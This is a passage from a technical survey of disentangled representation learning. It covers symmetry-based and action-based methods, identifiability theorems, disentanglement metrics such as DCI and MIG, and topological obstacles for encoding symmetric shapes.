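Tonnaer and colleagues applied the score to six standard variational autoencoders, with ten training runs of each on five sets of pictures. Three sets had 4,096 pictures each, one for every combination of two circular attributes with 64 values. They showed a white square that shifts in two directions and wraps around, an arrow that turns and changes hue, and an aeroplane that does the same. The other two sets showed many objects, each turning about a vertical axis. The table compares these models with two versions of their own model, LSBD-VAE, which has to encode each circular attribute as a point on a circle. One version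 learned only from unlabelled pictures. The other also learned from labels giving the transformation between pictures, and every picture was part of a labelled comparison.

| Pictures | Six standard models | Circles, no labels | Circles, full labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.63–1.91 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Arrow | 1.01–1.62 | 1.63 | 0.00 |
| Aeroplane | 1.29–1.48 | 1.17 | 0.13 |
| 626 aeroplane models | 0.28–0.42 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
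| 100 household objects | 0.41–0.58 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

None of the standard models comes close to a linear disentangled code, though some do well on older tests. On the arrow pictures, a plain variational autoencoder had a modularity of 0.96 but still scored 1.32 here. Even if these models had no reason to use circles, adding circles alone would not be enough, because the model in the third column had them by construction and did no better.

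The improvement came from the labels, and fairly few were enough. LSBD-VAE uses its own score as a training penalty on each labelled set of pictures. It scored 0.00 on the square with 512 labelled pairs, which involve a quarter of the pictures, and 0.00 on the arrow with 768 pairs. It also worked with 50 random walks of 100 steps each, the kind of record a robot could keep of its own movements, scoring 0.005 on the square and 0.016 on the arrow. However, the designer has to know and specify in advance which group acts on the pictures and how it divides.

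### What still pictures leave open

In 2019, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues had already given a reason to expect this pattern when they proved that still pictures are not enough to determine the order in which the action "next colour" goes through the colours. If an encoder gives every state its own code, any one rule for changing codes can be equivariant for only one of the possible orders.

By their theorem, at least *n* · *m*! − 1 other worlds have the same pictures, where *n* is the number of subgroups and *m* is the smallest number of values of any attribute. This bound is too high in some cases. With three colours as the only attribute, the formula gives five, but three colours have only two cyclic orders, so there is one other world, or two counting a world where the moves do nothing. The conclusion still holds, because the argument needs only one alternative.

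The damage is greater for linear codes than for codes in general. Under the general definition, someone who discovers the true order of the colours can keep the encoder and replace the rule for changing codes. Under the linear definition, the encoder may have to change too. If it has placed five colours at the corners of a regular pentagon, only four of the 24 possible cyclic orders correspond to rotations of the pentagon. For the other 20, no matrix takes each colour to its successor, so the encoder has to place the colours differently.

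Pictures do contain hints about order. An object at position 1 covers some of the same pixels as at position 2, which probably explains how a model trained on still pictures could line up the positions in Higgins and colleagues' grid world. Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, tested what happens without such hints. They replaced the pictures of a ball on a wrap-around grid with lists that contained a single 1 to mark the ball's cell, so that no two cells looked more alike than any others. Two autoencoders that learned from single observations found no structure at all. Quessard and colleagues' own model, which learned from sequences of moves, still recovered the grid and its wrap-around. (Still images face a further obstacle when researchers rely on statistical independence instead of moves, but that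 result has a different proof.)

### One matrix per action

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a model called Forward-VAE to learn a linear code from triples of a picture, an action and the next picture. The pictures show a disc that moves left, right, up or down and wraps around at the edges. Each of the four actions has its own 4 by 4 matrix. The model encodes both pictures and multiplies the first picture's code by the action's matrix. Training adjusts the encoder and the matrix together to bring the product closer to the second picture's code. The model is also trained to reconstruct pictures, as is usual for a VAE.

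The matrices were very close to ideal rotations of about 60 degrees, with a mean squared difference of order 10<sup>−4</sup>. CCI-VAE, which also had four numbers available, used two of them for *x* and *y* and ignored the others. Tonnaer and colleagues repeated the Forward-VAE experiment and confirmed the result, with a score of 0.012 on their measure, but they could not get reasonable results from the same model on their own pictures.

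The separation of *x* from *y*, however, was built into the model. Training could change only one 2 by 2 block of each matrix, with one block assigned in advance to horizontal actions and the other to vertical ones. When all 16 entries of each matrix could vary, the code was still linear but mixed *x* with *y*. Training for prediction alone does not favor the unmixed code, because applying the same shear to every code and adjusting the matrices to match gives equally accurate predictions.

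Quessard and colleagues removed the need for the fixed blocks. Their model represents each action as a rotation in *n* dimensions, written as a product of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 simple rotations, each in the plane of two coordinates, so four dimensions give six adjustable angles per action. In training, the model encodes one picture, multiplies the code by the matrices of the next several actions, and decodes the result, which is compared with the picture that actually followed. An added penalty, the sum of the squares of all an action's angles except the largest, is zero for an action that rotates a single plane and positive for one that rotates several.

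On a 10 by 10 grid with wrap-around, the matrices for up and down rotated one plane by 36 degrees in opposite directions, and those for left and right did the same in another plane. The penalty measure fell to 0.00012, compared with 0.32 for a model trained without the penalty. Both models learned the wrap-around, but only the penalised one separated vertical from horizontal movement.

A harder test used a teapot that could turn by 72 degrees either way about any of three axes, in front of a background that cycled through five colours. The model used two dimensions for the colour and three for the orientation, with all three kinds of turn sharing the orientation dimensions. The definition calls for this division because rotations about different axes cannot have independent parts of the representation. The data distinguished the eight actions only by their effects.

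The penalty depends on which planes each action turns, so the split it selects depends on the actions. For a robot whose two levers each change position and colour at once, the code for the ring world with the lowest penalty would have one plane for *p* + *c* and another for *p* − *c*.

Quessard and colleagues also tested whether linear codes help prediction. They trained each model 20 times on ten-step sequences in a 5 by 5 grid, then measured how its errors grew over longer sequences. Errors grew quickly in a model that decoded a picture and re-encoded it at every step. They grew more slowly in models that multiplied matrices, and the model with penalised matrices did best, presumably because simple rotations come closer to returning to their starting point.

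The evidence for other uses is weaker. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a random forest to work out from two successive codes which action had occurred between them. The linear code was best when data were plentiful and the classifier had to be small, but a disentangled non-linear code was better when data were scarce and the classifier could be large. Every code reached full accuracy with enough data and a large enough classifier. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call the advantage not very substantial, as one would expect in so simple a task.

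### Learning without action labels

Both methods need to know which action took place, but video usually comes without that information. In *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020) first checked whether standard models contained unnoticed linear structure, then looked for ways to do without action labels.

For the check, they trained six standard autoencoders on the moving disc, froze them, and fitted the best rotation matrices they could. The fit included a change of axes for each action, in case the planes of rotation were not aligned with the axes of the code. They divided the error in predicting the next code by the typical distance between codes. This relative error was 0.05 for Forward-VAE and between 0.16 and 0.61 for the standard models. The standard models had not learned the rotation structure, though the check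 rests on three runs per model and one toy world.

Painter and colleagues also introduced an independence score, which compares the directions in which actions from different subgroups move a code and equals 1 if the directions are always at right angles. Forward-VAE scored 0.93, and the standard models scored from 0.29 to 0.81. The score is easier to compute than Tonnaer and colleagues' but less informative, because a code that stores *x* and *y* as two plain numbers would score 1 even though no matrix can carry out its wrap-around.

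Painter and colleagues' own model, RGrVAE, has a set of matrices and a small network that estimates which one applies. The network takes two successive images and assigns each matrix a probability. The model samples a matrix from these probabilities, multiplies the earlier image's code by it, and measures how much closer the result is to the later image's code than the earlier code was. This improvement serves as a reward, as in reinforcement learning, and makes the network more likely to choose the same matrix for similar pairs. The matrices are trained at the same time to predict the later code better.

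On the moving disc, RGrVAE reached an independence score of 0.96, against 0.99 for Forward-VAE with labels. When given more matrices than it needed, it settled on about one for each true action and used four to six in total, where four would do. It still learned with photographs behind the disc, but needed 919 passes through the data, up from about 176. On dSprites, which contains images of small white shapes that vary in size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position, it learned four separate symmetries from pixels, with an independence score of 0.985 against 0.88 for a plain variational autoencoder. The rotation it found had four steps instead of ten, because a square or an oval looks the same after certain turns.

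Even without labels, each pair of pictures still differed by a single action on a single attribute, so the selection of pairs supplied much of the information that the labels had. When the pictures were several actions apart, the estimated rotations became gradually less accurate. In the disc experiment, the designers had also given each pair of code numbers its own two rotations, so the separation into planes was built in from the start. Painter and colleagues suggest that video might provide suitable pairs, since few things change between neighbouring frames, but they did not test this.

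In his doctoral thesis, *On the Learning and Structure of Symmetry Based Disentangled Representations*, Painter (2022) reported that learning without labels performs about as well as learning with them. He also found that linear disentangled codes predicted both attributes and actions better than standard disentangled codes did.

Linear codes predictably score badly on some older measures of disentanglement. The mutual information gap, for example, measures how clearly one number stands out as the best guide to each attribute. Forward-VAE scored only 0.02 on it because it encodes each attribute as a position on a circle, which takes two numbers. Researchers who rank models by such a measure would reject a code that meets the linear definition almost exactly.

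### World models with a built-in group

A world model predicts what an agent's actions will do, so the agent can plan without trying everything. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* builds the circle into such a model differently, by representing a circular attribute as a single angle. Each action adds an amount to that angle, wrapping around at 360 degrees. The designer chooses the circle, and the model learns how far each action turns the angle. This representation is disentangled but not strictly linear, though taking the cosine and sine of each angle gives the circle code.

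In the simplest test, an agent moved along a row of seven cells that wrapped around, and the model's input for each cell was only a list of zeros with a single 1. The model learned to add one seventh of a full turn per step. Because it has no decoder, it could predict accurately by giving every state the same code. To prevent this, training also pushes apart the codes of states that did not follow one another, which adds the explicitness that the symmetry definition does not require.

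The code can also have ordinary coordinates, alongside the angles, for things that have no symmetry. The training penalty on unwanted changes keeps the two kinds apart, but the designer has to list the coordinates that each action should leave unchanged. In the reported experiments, this approach gave better predictions than fully unstructured models and better learning on later tasks, including in first-person views of three-dimensional scenes. The gain comes from knowledge the designer supplied. If the designer treats a row with a wall at the end as a circle, the model can't discover the mistake, though it may predict badly at the wall.

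### Actions that reveal hidden properties

The actions discussed so far change the state. In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) start from laboratory physics, where an action is often an experiment that measures an object's properties without changing them. The result of weighing a particle depends on its mass *m*, and the force on it in an electric field depends on its charge *q*. The code separates these properties because different experiments depend on different ones, and no group acts on it.

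Their framework assumes an observation *x* that contains enough information to recover every hidden property, and a finite set of allowed experiments, each with a definite outcome for each *x*. A code is an action-induced representation if, for each experiment, some fixed selection of its numbers is enough to predict the outcome. It is minimal if nothing is redundant, in which case the selected numbers are a continuous function of the outcome and all the numbers in the code can vary freely.

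The main theorem applies to any two minimal codes for the same experiments, provided that the possible values of each code form a convex set. The numbers that several experiments share in one code determine the corresponding numbers in the other, and vice versa, without depending on any other numbers. Every such code therefore separates what the experiments share from the rest, up to a relabelling of the shared values.

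In the particle example, whether every minimal code separates mass from charge depends on which experiments are available. If one can measure the weight alone, the electric force alone, or both together, every minimal code separates them. If one cannot measure the electric force alone, (*m*, *m* + *q*) is also a minimal code. One coordinate still encodes mass alone, because both remaining experiments require it, but the other may mix charge with mass.

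Muñoz-Gil and colleagues then built a model, VAIR, to find such codes. One encoder takes the observation and produces the code. Another takes only the choice of experiment and sets how much noise to add to each number in the code. Training favours adding enough noise to hide every number that the experiment doesn't need. The theorem applies to minimal codes, but the argument that this training produces them is heuristic, so the evidence for the model itself comes from experiments.

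In an artificial test with four hidden properties, one experiment depended on the first two and the other on the last three. VAIR used four of its six available numbers, and one of these tracked only the second property, which both experiments depended on. Over 20 runs, VAIR isolated this property almost completely, and better than four other autoencoders, including two that also received the choice of experiment in their decoders. The remaining properties stayed partly mixed, which the theorem allows.

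In one simulation, a model had to predict a particle's path in two experiments, a collision with a heavier body and motion in an electric field. It learned mass and the ratio *q*/*m*, because the path in an electric field depends on charge and mass only through that ratio. Mass and charge, the pair a physicist would probably write down, did not form a minimal code for these experiments. When the simulation added a strong magnetic field that was always on, both paths depended on both properties, and the model mixed mass and charge together.

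The last test used pairs of quantum bits, whose joint state takes 15 numbers to describe. VAIR received the probabilities of 75 random measurement results and had to predict the outcome of one of 15 standard measurements. It represented each of the 15 measurements with a separate number, which reproduces a description physicists already use. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues note that the model would learn a completely different code if it had to predict a different set of measurements.

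## Recovering attributes from unlabelled images

Learning from actions requires a record of those actions, which most image collections lack. An older and larger body of work uses only still images. It defines attributes statistically, as independent random variables, so a good code should consist of independent numbers. Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, gives a minimal version of this definition that keeps Schmidhuber's independence condition but drops his condition that the input can be reconstructed from the code.

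### The β-VAE objective

For each picture *x*, the encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean and a noise level for every number in the code. Together they define a distribution *q*(*z*|*x*), and the decoder receives a code *z* drawn from it. A fixed prior *p*(*z*) treats the numbers as independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Training adjusts both networks to minimise, on average over the pictures,

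−E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] + β KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large when the original picture is improbable given its code. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of codes for a picture lies from the prior and is zero only when the two coincide. It therefore penalises storing information in the code. An ordinary variational autoencoder has β = 1. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) raised β above 1 and called the result β-VAE. Its codes often separated attributes better, but its pictures were blurrier.

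Averaging the second term over all the pictures helps explain both effects, because the average splits exactly into three parts:

*I*(*x*; *z*) + KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ ∏<sub>*j*</sub> *q*(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>)) + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> KL(*q*(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>) ‖ *p*(*z*<sub>*j*</sub>)).

Here *q*(*z*) is the distribution of codes over the whole collection. The mutual information *I*(*x*; *z*) is how much information a code contains about its picture. The middle part, the **total correlation**, is zero exactly when the numbers in the code are independent. The last part only pulls the distribution of each number towards a standard Gaussian. Since β multiplies all three parts, a high β encourages independence but also penalises informative codes.

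Two variants of β-VAE from 2018 increase the penalty on total correlation alone. FactorVAE, by Kim and Mnih, adds a total-correlation penalty to the ordinary VAE objective. It estimates total correlation by training a second network to distinguish real codes from codes whose numbers come from different images. β-TCVAE, by Chen, Li and colleagues, who derived the three-part split, estimates total correlation from each batch of images. Both lose less detail than β-VAE for a similar degree of independence.

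In the ring world, with all 25 pictures equally common, the code (*p*, *p*) has a total correlation of log 5 and the code (*p*, *c*) has a total correlation of zero. The code (*p* + *c*, *p* − *c*) modulo 5 also has a total correlation of zero, because each of the 25 pairs of remainders occurs exactly once. The penalty is therefore the same for the code that separates position from colour and the code that mixes them.

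### Rotating a Gaussian code by 45 degrees

The same problem arises with continuous attributes. Suppose a ball's position and size, suitably scaled, are independent standard Gaussian variables *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, and a decoder *g* draws the picture. Turn the plane of codes by 45 degrees:

*u*<sub>1</sub> = (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)/√2, *u*<sub>2</sub> = (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)/√2.

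The density of (*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>) depends only on *z*<sub>1</sub>² + *z*<sub>2</sub>², which equals *u*<sub>1</sub>² + *u*<sub>2</sub>², so *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are also independent standard Gaussians. A second decoder can rotate its input back by 45 degrees and then apply *g*. The two models generate every picture with the same probability, and both have a total correlation of zero. In the second model, however, changing either number alters both position and size. Because the two models have the same distribution of pictures, collecting more pictures cannot help to choose between them.

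Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any independent continuous attributes, there are infinitely many other codes whose numbers are just as independent and which generate the same pictures, but which mix every attribute into every number. One such code comes from stretching each attribute until it is Gaussian, rotating the result, and then undoing the stretching. Hyvärinen and Pajunen found the same kind of ambiguity in 1999 while studying independent component analysis, the recovery of independent signals from their mixtures.

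The ambiguity comes from allowing any decoder. If the data are instead a linear mixture of independent signals, at most one of them Gaussian, they determine the signals up to order and scale. The 2019 theorem therefore leaves open whether some restriction on nonlinear decoders, or on the data, would be enough to recover the attributes.

### Scoring codes against known attributes

Researchers measure success mostly on computer-drawn collections, for which they know every picture's true attributes. Shapes3D, for example, varies the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and angle. Three scores are common, each with a maximum of 1. Because these scores require the true attributes, researchers cannot use them to guide a model's training on unlabelled pictures.

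**DCI** (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, though papers often report only the disentanglement part under that name. A classifier learns to predict each attribute from the code, which shows how important each number in the code is for each attribute. A number's importances are rescaled to sum to 1, and its score is 1 minus their entropy, with the number of attributes as the base of the logarithm. With two attributes, a number whose importance is 90 per cent for position and 10 per cent for colour scores 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The final score is the average of these scores, weighted by each number's importance.

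To compute the **FactorVAE score**, Kim and Mnih draw a batch of pictures that share the value of one attribute and find the number in the code that varies least, relative to its usual variation. They repeat this for many batches and link each number to an attribute by majority vote. The score is how often this rule names the attribute they held fixed.

Chen and colleagues introduced the **mutual information gap** (MIG). For each attribute, it measures how much information each number carries about the attribute, subtracts the second-highest amount from the highest, and divides the difference by the attribute's entropy. The score is the average over attributes.

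The scores can differ for a code that stores position twice, (*p*, *p*, *c*). Both copies carry the full log 5 of information about position, so the gap for position is 0. Only the last number carries information about colour, so the gap for colour is log 5 / log 5 = 1. MIG is the average, 0.5. DCI is 1, because each number matters for only one attribute. The FactorVAE score is also 1, since fixing position keeps the two copies constant and fixing colour keeps the last number constant.

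| Code of the state (*p*, *c*) | DCI | FactorVAE score | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*p*, *c*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (*p*, *p*, *c*) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (*p* + *c*, *p* − *c*) modulo 5 | 0 | about 0.5 (chance) | 0 |

In the last row, neither remainder alone contains any information about position or colour, so a classifier needs both remainders to predict either attribute. In Ridgeway and Mozer's terms, DCI and the FactorVAE score measure modularity, and MIG also requires compactness.

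Locatello and colleagues used these and other scores in a study that influenced the field for years. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six variants of the variational autoencoder and seven collections of pictures. The random seed, which sets a network's starting values, and the strength of the penalty affected the scores more than the choice of objective did. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. They also could not confirm that a classifier needs fewer labelled examples when trained on a code with a higher score, a benefit often claimed for disentanglement. These results cover one family of models, tested mostly on simple artificial pictures.

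### Attributes as orthogonal effects

Several replies to the impossibility result appeared in 2026. In the most direct, *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer define attributes by their effects on the picture, without requiring them to be independent. Their definition builds on work that Gresele and colleagues began in 2021.

A white bar on a black row of pixels has centre *p* and half-width *s*. Moving the bar right brightens pixels at its right end and darkens pixels at its left end, while widening it brightens both ends. The pixel-by-pixel products of these two effects are positive at the right end and equally negative at the left, so they sum to zero, which means the effects are orthogonal. For a decoder *f* that maps a code *z* to an image, the orthogonality condition is that (∂*f*/∂*z*<sub>*i*</sub>) · (∂*f*/∂*z*<sub>*j*</sub>) = 0 for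 every pair of different attributes *i* and *j*, at every point of the code space.

The full set of assumptions is longer:

1. The decoder is invertible and real-analytic, which means that its behaviour near one point determines it everywhere.
2. The decoder stays well behaved at the ends of each attribute's range. Pushing one attribute to its limit does not erase the others or send the picture off to infinity.
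3. Different attributes have orthogonal effects at every point.
4. Attributes have no purely joint effects. Two decoders that generate the same pictures each assign a set of perpendicular directions to a picture, one per attribute, and a rotation relates the two sets. If, at some point, this rotation has no change of any order along each single attribute, then it has none when several attributes vary together.
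5. The code space is bounded and has no holes, and every combination of attribute values can occur. After a separate stretching of each attribute, the possible codes fill a box.

Under these assumptions, any two models that generate the same distribution of images have the same attributes, up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. The attributes may be statistically dependent. A companion theorem replaces the fifth assumption with independence and allows at most one attribute to be Gaussian.

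The proof compares the code spaces of two such models. The map from one box to the other must send corners to corners and edges to edges. Only one attribute varies along an edge, and the geometry there allows the rotation in the fourth assumption only to reorder the axes and change their signs. The rotation therefore stays constant along every edge that meets at a corner. The fourth assumption extends this to all directions at the corner, and analyticity extends it to the rest of the box.

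Simon and colleagues use a ball on a field to show why they need the fifth assumption. One can describe the ball's position by its distances along the two sides, *x* and *y*, or by its distance *r* and direction θ from the centre. A small change in *x* moves the ball at right angles to a small change in *y*, and the same is true of *r* and θ. On a rectangular field, the largest values of *r* occur only towards the corners, so some combinations of *r* and θ are impossible, while every combination of *x* and *y* is possible. The assumption therefore selects *x* and *y*, though on a field shaped like a slice of a ring it would select *r* and θ.

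The bar has the same ambiguity. The positions of its two ends, *p* − *s* and *p* + *s*, also have orthogonal effects, because moving each end changes different pixels. The attributes are centre and half-width if the pictures contain every combination of those two, and the positions of the ends if the pictures contain every combination of those instead. The attributes therefore depend on the range of the data as well as on the decoder.

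### What the theorem overturns

Simon and colleagues present their work as a challenge to the impossibility claims, but the two theorems do not conflict, because the 2026 theorem excludes most decoders while the 2019 theorem allows all of them. The new result does refute a broader belief that grew out of the 2019 theorem, that recovering attributes from unlabelled images always requires independent attributes or some supervision.

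The 45-degree example still applies, but in fewer cases. Rotating a code usually makes the effects of its two attributes on the image no longer orthogonal, but not if the effects are equally strong, as they are for the bar's centre and half-width. If the centre and half-width were independent Gaussians with the same spread, the positions of the two ends would also be independent Gaussians with orthogonal effects, and the images would give no reason to prefer either description. The companion theorem excludes this case by allowing at most one Gaussian attribute.

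Some attributes that people care about do not have orthogonal effects. Turning up the light brightens every pixel of a grey object and its background, and painting the object a paler grey brightens the object's pixels. The product of the two effects is positive at each pixel on the object and zero elsewhere, so the products sum to more than zero. Light and paint can be changed separately, but they violate the third assumption. Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of what a concept is, not as a property to verify in each dataset. The theorem therefore recovers attributes in their sense, which may differ from the attributes a person would list.

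*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) reaches identifiability without using orthogonality. The decoder must be piecewise affine, as ReLU networks are, and the codes must follow a mixture of several Gaussian clusters. One further condition is that no rotation or other affine change of the code space maps the mixture onto itself. A single round Gaussian fails this condition, which is why the 45-degree rotation works. Together, the conditions determine the code up to one affine map. If the numbers in the code are also independent within each cluster, only their order, scale and offset remain ambiguous.

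### Tests of orthogonality

Simon and colleagues tested their theorems on artificial data with three, six or nine hidden numbers, which they passed through known maps with orthogonal effects. They trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that give the exact probability of each data point. Half were trained with a penalty on non-orthogonal effects. With six independent hidden numbers, the average correlation between true and recovered values was 0.96 with the penalty and 0.71 without it, and MIG was 0.61 with the penalty and 0.08 without it. Results were similar when the hidden numbers were dependent. With nine numbers, more runs got stuck in solutions that folded the code space onto itself. An extra penalty at the edges of the space reduced the problem but required some knowledge of the space's shape.

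The penalty in these experiments enforces only the third assumption, so they provide little evidence about how much the fourth matters. They also did not use images, because calculating every effect at each training step would take too much computation.

The flows also offer evidence about why variational autoencoders disentangle. Training a flow penalises total correlation as much as training a variational autoencoder does, yet ordinary flows do not disentangle. Simon and colleagues conclude that independence is not enough, and propose that the separate noise the encoder adds to each number explains the difference. Reizinger and colleagues had shown in 2022 that this noise favours orthogonal effects. To test the explanation, Simon and colleagues gave a β-VAE a more flexible kind of noise that lacks this bias. DCI fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. The β-VAE's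 scores on Shapes3D varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.30, but all five scores they computed fell on both collections.

In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) made the orthogonality penalty practical to compute for images by estimating it from one randomly chosen coordinate of the code per image. The estimate is correct on average. Training takes 2.5 times as long as for an ordinary flow. On small photographs of faces, two runs with different seeds had about 121 features in common, and about 154 after longer training. Tuned variational autoencoders had at most 16 in common, and ordinary flows had none.

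However, reproducible features need not be the true attributes. Principal component analysis reproduced 653 features on the same faces because its solution is nearly unique by construction. On Shapes3D, where the true attributes are known, the flow with the orthogonality penalty scored higher than β-TCVAE on DCI (0.52 vs. 0.42) but lower on MIG (0.15 vs. 0.31).

### The spread between runs

Newer models score much higher, but their results still depend partly on chance. Rasal, Kori and colleagues studied diffusion autoencoders, whose decoder uses the code to turn noise into a picture step by step, in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026). They trained a small one 25 times on Shapes3D with the same architecture and objective. All runs produced pictures of similar quality, but their codes differed greatly.

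The runs followed two patterns. In a "reconstruction regime", picture quality improved quickly and disentanglement lagged behind. In a "disentanglement regime", both improved gradually, and the final codes were better. Statistical clustering put 13 runs in the first group and 12 in the second.

The division was less clear when Rasal and colleagues compressed the pictures with a network trained for longer. Clustering then favoured a single continuous spectrum, though early disentanglement still predicted the final scores, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.78. Over the 25 runs, the final DCI ranged from 0.63 to 0.95, the FactorVAE score from 0.68 to 1.00, and MIG from 0.13 to 0.57. As in 2019, telling a good run from a bad one required labels.

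Rasal and colleagues suspected two causes. Diffusion decoders usually contain shortcuts that let image detail bypass the layers that read the code, and training on certain noise levels early may reward quick reconstruction. Their method, SteeringDRL, nearly closes the shortcuts at the start of training and begins with lightly corrupted images, then widens the range of noise levels. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs of a larger model on Shapes3D.

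| Model | DCI | FactorVAE score | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, EncDiff | 0.83 ± 0.10 | 0.92 ± 0.09 | 0.22 ± 0.09 |
| EncDiff, with noise levels weighted differently in the loss | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.10 |
| SteeringDRL | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.35 ± 0.06 |

The different weighting alone accounts for most of the gain in average scores. The other changes mainly make the results more consistent, roughly halving the spread between runs.

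The table also shows that the models' apparent success depends heavily on the score used. Their DCI of 0.93 suggests near success, but their MIG of 0.35 suggests failure. Their codes have ten numbers for six attributes, so several numbers may well describe the same attribute, as in the code (*p*, *p*, *c*).

SteeringDRL's gains varied on other datasets. With codes of 20 parts, it raised DCI from 0.26 to 0.62 on Cars3D, a collection of rendered cars. On MPI3D-toy, which shows a robot arm holding objects, DCI rose only from 0.67 to 0.69, and the FactorVAE score fell from 0.90 to 0.87.

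Flow matching, a relative of diffusion, trains a network to predict the velocity that carries random noise along a straight line to a picture. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a DCI of 0.98 on Shapes3D and 0.71 on MPI3D-toy, where FactorVAE scores 0.24. The low scores of the 2019 generation of models therefore no longer show what models can reach on artificial pictures, although the theorem that led to pessimism about the field still holds.

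Chi and colleagues also use a penalty they call orthogonality, but it differs from orthogonality of effects. Their model splits the predicted velocity at each image location into positive shares, one for each part of the code. The products of two parts' shares can add up to zero only if the parts never act at the same location, so the penalty encourages parts to act on different regions. This suits wall colour and floor colour better than an object's colour and shape, which affect the same region. Without the penalty, DCI was still 0.95 on Shapes3D and 0.64 on MPI3D-toy, so most of the improvement over older models does not come from the penalty.

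The tests with more parts illustrate the problem with DCI. Going from 10 parts to 30 on MPI3D-toy raised DCI from 0.65 to 0.76 but lowered the completeness score from 0.61 to 0.57. Completeness measures how far the information about each attribute is concentrated in a few parts.

High disentanglement scores are also an uncertain guide to usefulness. Chi and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier keeps on Shapes3D when it is trained on 100 labelled examples instead of 10,000. It kept the most, 89 per cent, with their own model. It kept 77 per cent with EncDiff, which had a DCI of 0.97 in their comparison, and 86 per cent with another diffusion model that had a lower DCI of 0.94.

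### Three ideas of one attribute

The statistical, geometric and symmetry definitions differ on simple cases. The table shows when the candidates count as separate attributes under each definition. For the symmetry definition, it ignores the limits of the candidates' ranges.

| Candidates | Independence | Orthogonal effects | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and colour, when balls on the left are usually red | No | Yes, if every combination occurs | Yes |
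| Light and paint, chosen independently | Yes | No | Yes |
| The two ends of a bar | Yes, if they vary independently | Yes, if every combination occurs | Yes, if the chosen split moves each end separately |
| Three angles that describe a solid object's orientation | Yes, if all orientations are equally likely | Only if their effects on the pixels are orthogonal | No, orientation is one attribute |

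Independence depends on how often each combination of attributes occurs, so adding more images of red balls on the right can change which codes count as disentangled. Orthogonality depends on the pixels and on which combinations are possible, but not on how often they occur. The symmetry definition depends on neither pixels nor frequency. It starts from a group already split into parts, and Wu points out that it comes with no theorem about recovering that split from data in any particular class of models.

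Cunningham keeps independence but applies it near one image at a time, using a measure of distance between images that can come from an existing encoder, so the encoder does not have to be invertible. His experiments have so far recovered known sources in controlled settings.

Simon and colleagues' theorem does not cover circular attributes such as hue, because it requires the possible codes to fill a box and a circle has no ends. Cutting the circle open would turn it into an interval, but would cause the same problem at the wrap-around that CCI-VAE had in the grid world.

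## Why continuous encoders fail on symmetric shapes

Giving a circular attribute its own circle removes the jump at the wrap-around, as long as every picture shows the same object. When the objects vary in shape, another jump appears. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, traced it to shapes that look the same after a turn or a shift. They asked whether a code for pictures that each show one object can separate the object's shape from its pose (its position or orientation).

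The argument concerns continuous encoders, meaning that the change in the code shrinks to zero as the change in the picture does. The usual neural networks are continuous.

### Three pixels and a triangle

In a picture made of three pixels in a row, a shift moves every pixel one place to the right, with the last returning to the front. Repeated shifts turn the picture (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), then (0, 0, 1), then (1, 0, 0) again. These three pictures form an **orbit**, the set of pictures that the transformations can produce from one of them.

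Suppose a code has a shape part, which is constant within an orbit and differs between orbits, and a position part, which changes with every shift and takes the same three values in every orbit. Shifting the all-black picture (0, 0, 0) leaves it unchanged, so its position part must stay the same. But the position part must also change with every shift, so no encoder, continuous or not, can produce such a code.

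Leaving out black and the other uniform pictures removes this contradiction, but the encoder still can't be continuous. The pictures (1 − *t*, *t*, 0) fade from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) as *t* goes from 0 to 1, and none of them is uniform. The position part has only three possible values, and it starts at one and ends at another, so it has to jump somewhere in between.

Such jumps also occur with more familiar pictures, such as an equilateral triangle. If the triangle has a tiny bump on one corner, turning the picture by 120 degrees moves the bump to another corner and changes nothing else. As the bump shrinks, the original and turned pictures approach the same plain triangle, but their angle codes must stay 120 degrees apart. An encoder that records the angle correctly is therefore discontinuous at the plain triangle. The same happens at every picture that some transformation leaves unchanged,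 such as a square, which looks the same after a 90-degree turn.

Only the pose part has to jump at symmetric pictures. The shape part can be differentiable there, although Bouchacourt and colleagues also argue that it cannot be. They show that one bump and two half-sized bumps have the same first-order effect on the shape part, and infer that the shape part cannot distinguish them, but their second-order effects can still differ. For three pixels (*a*, *b*, *c*), the numbers *a* + *b* + *c*, *ab* + *bc* + *ca*, *abc* and *a*²*b* + *b*²*c* + *c*²*a* are smooth and don't change under shifts, and any two orbits differ in at least one of them.

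### What the theorem assumes

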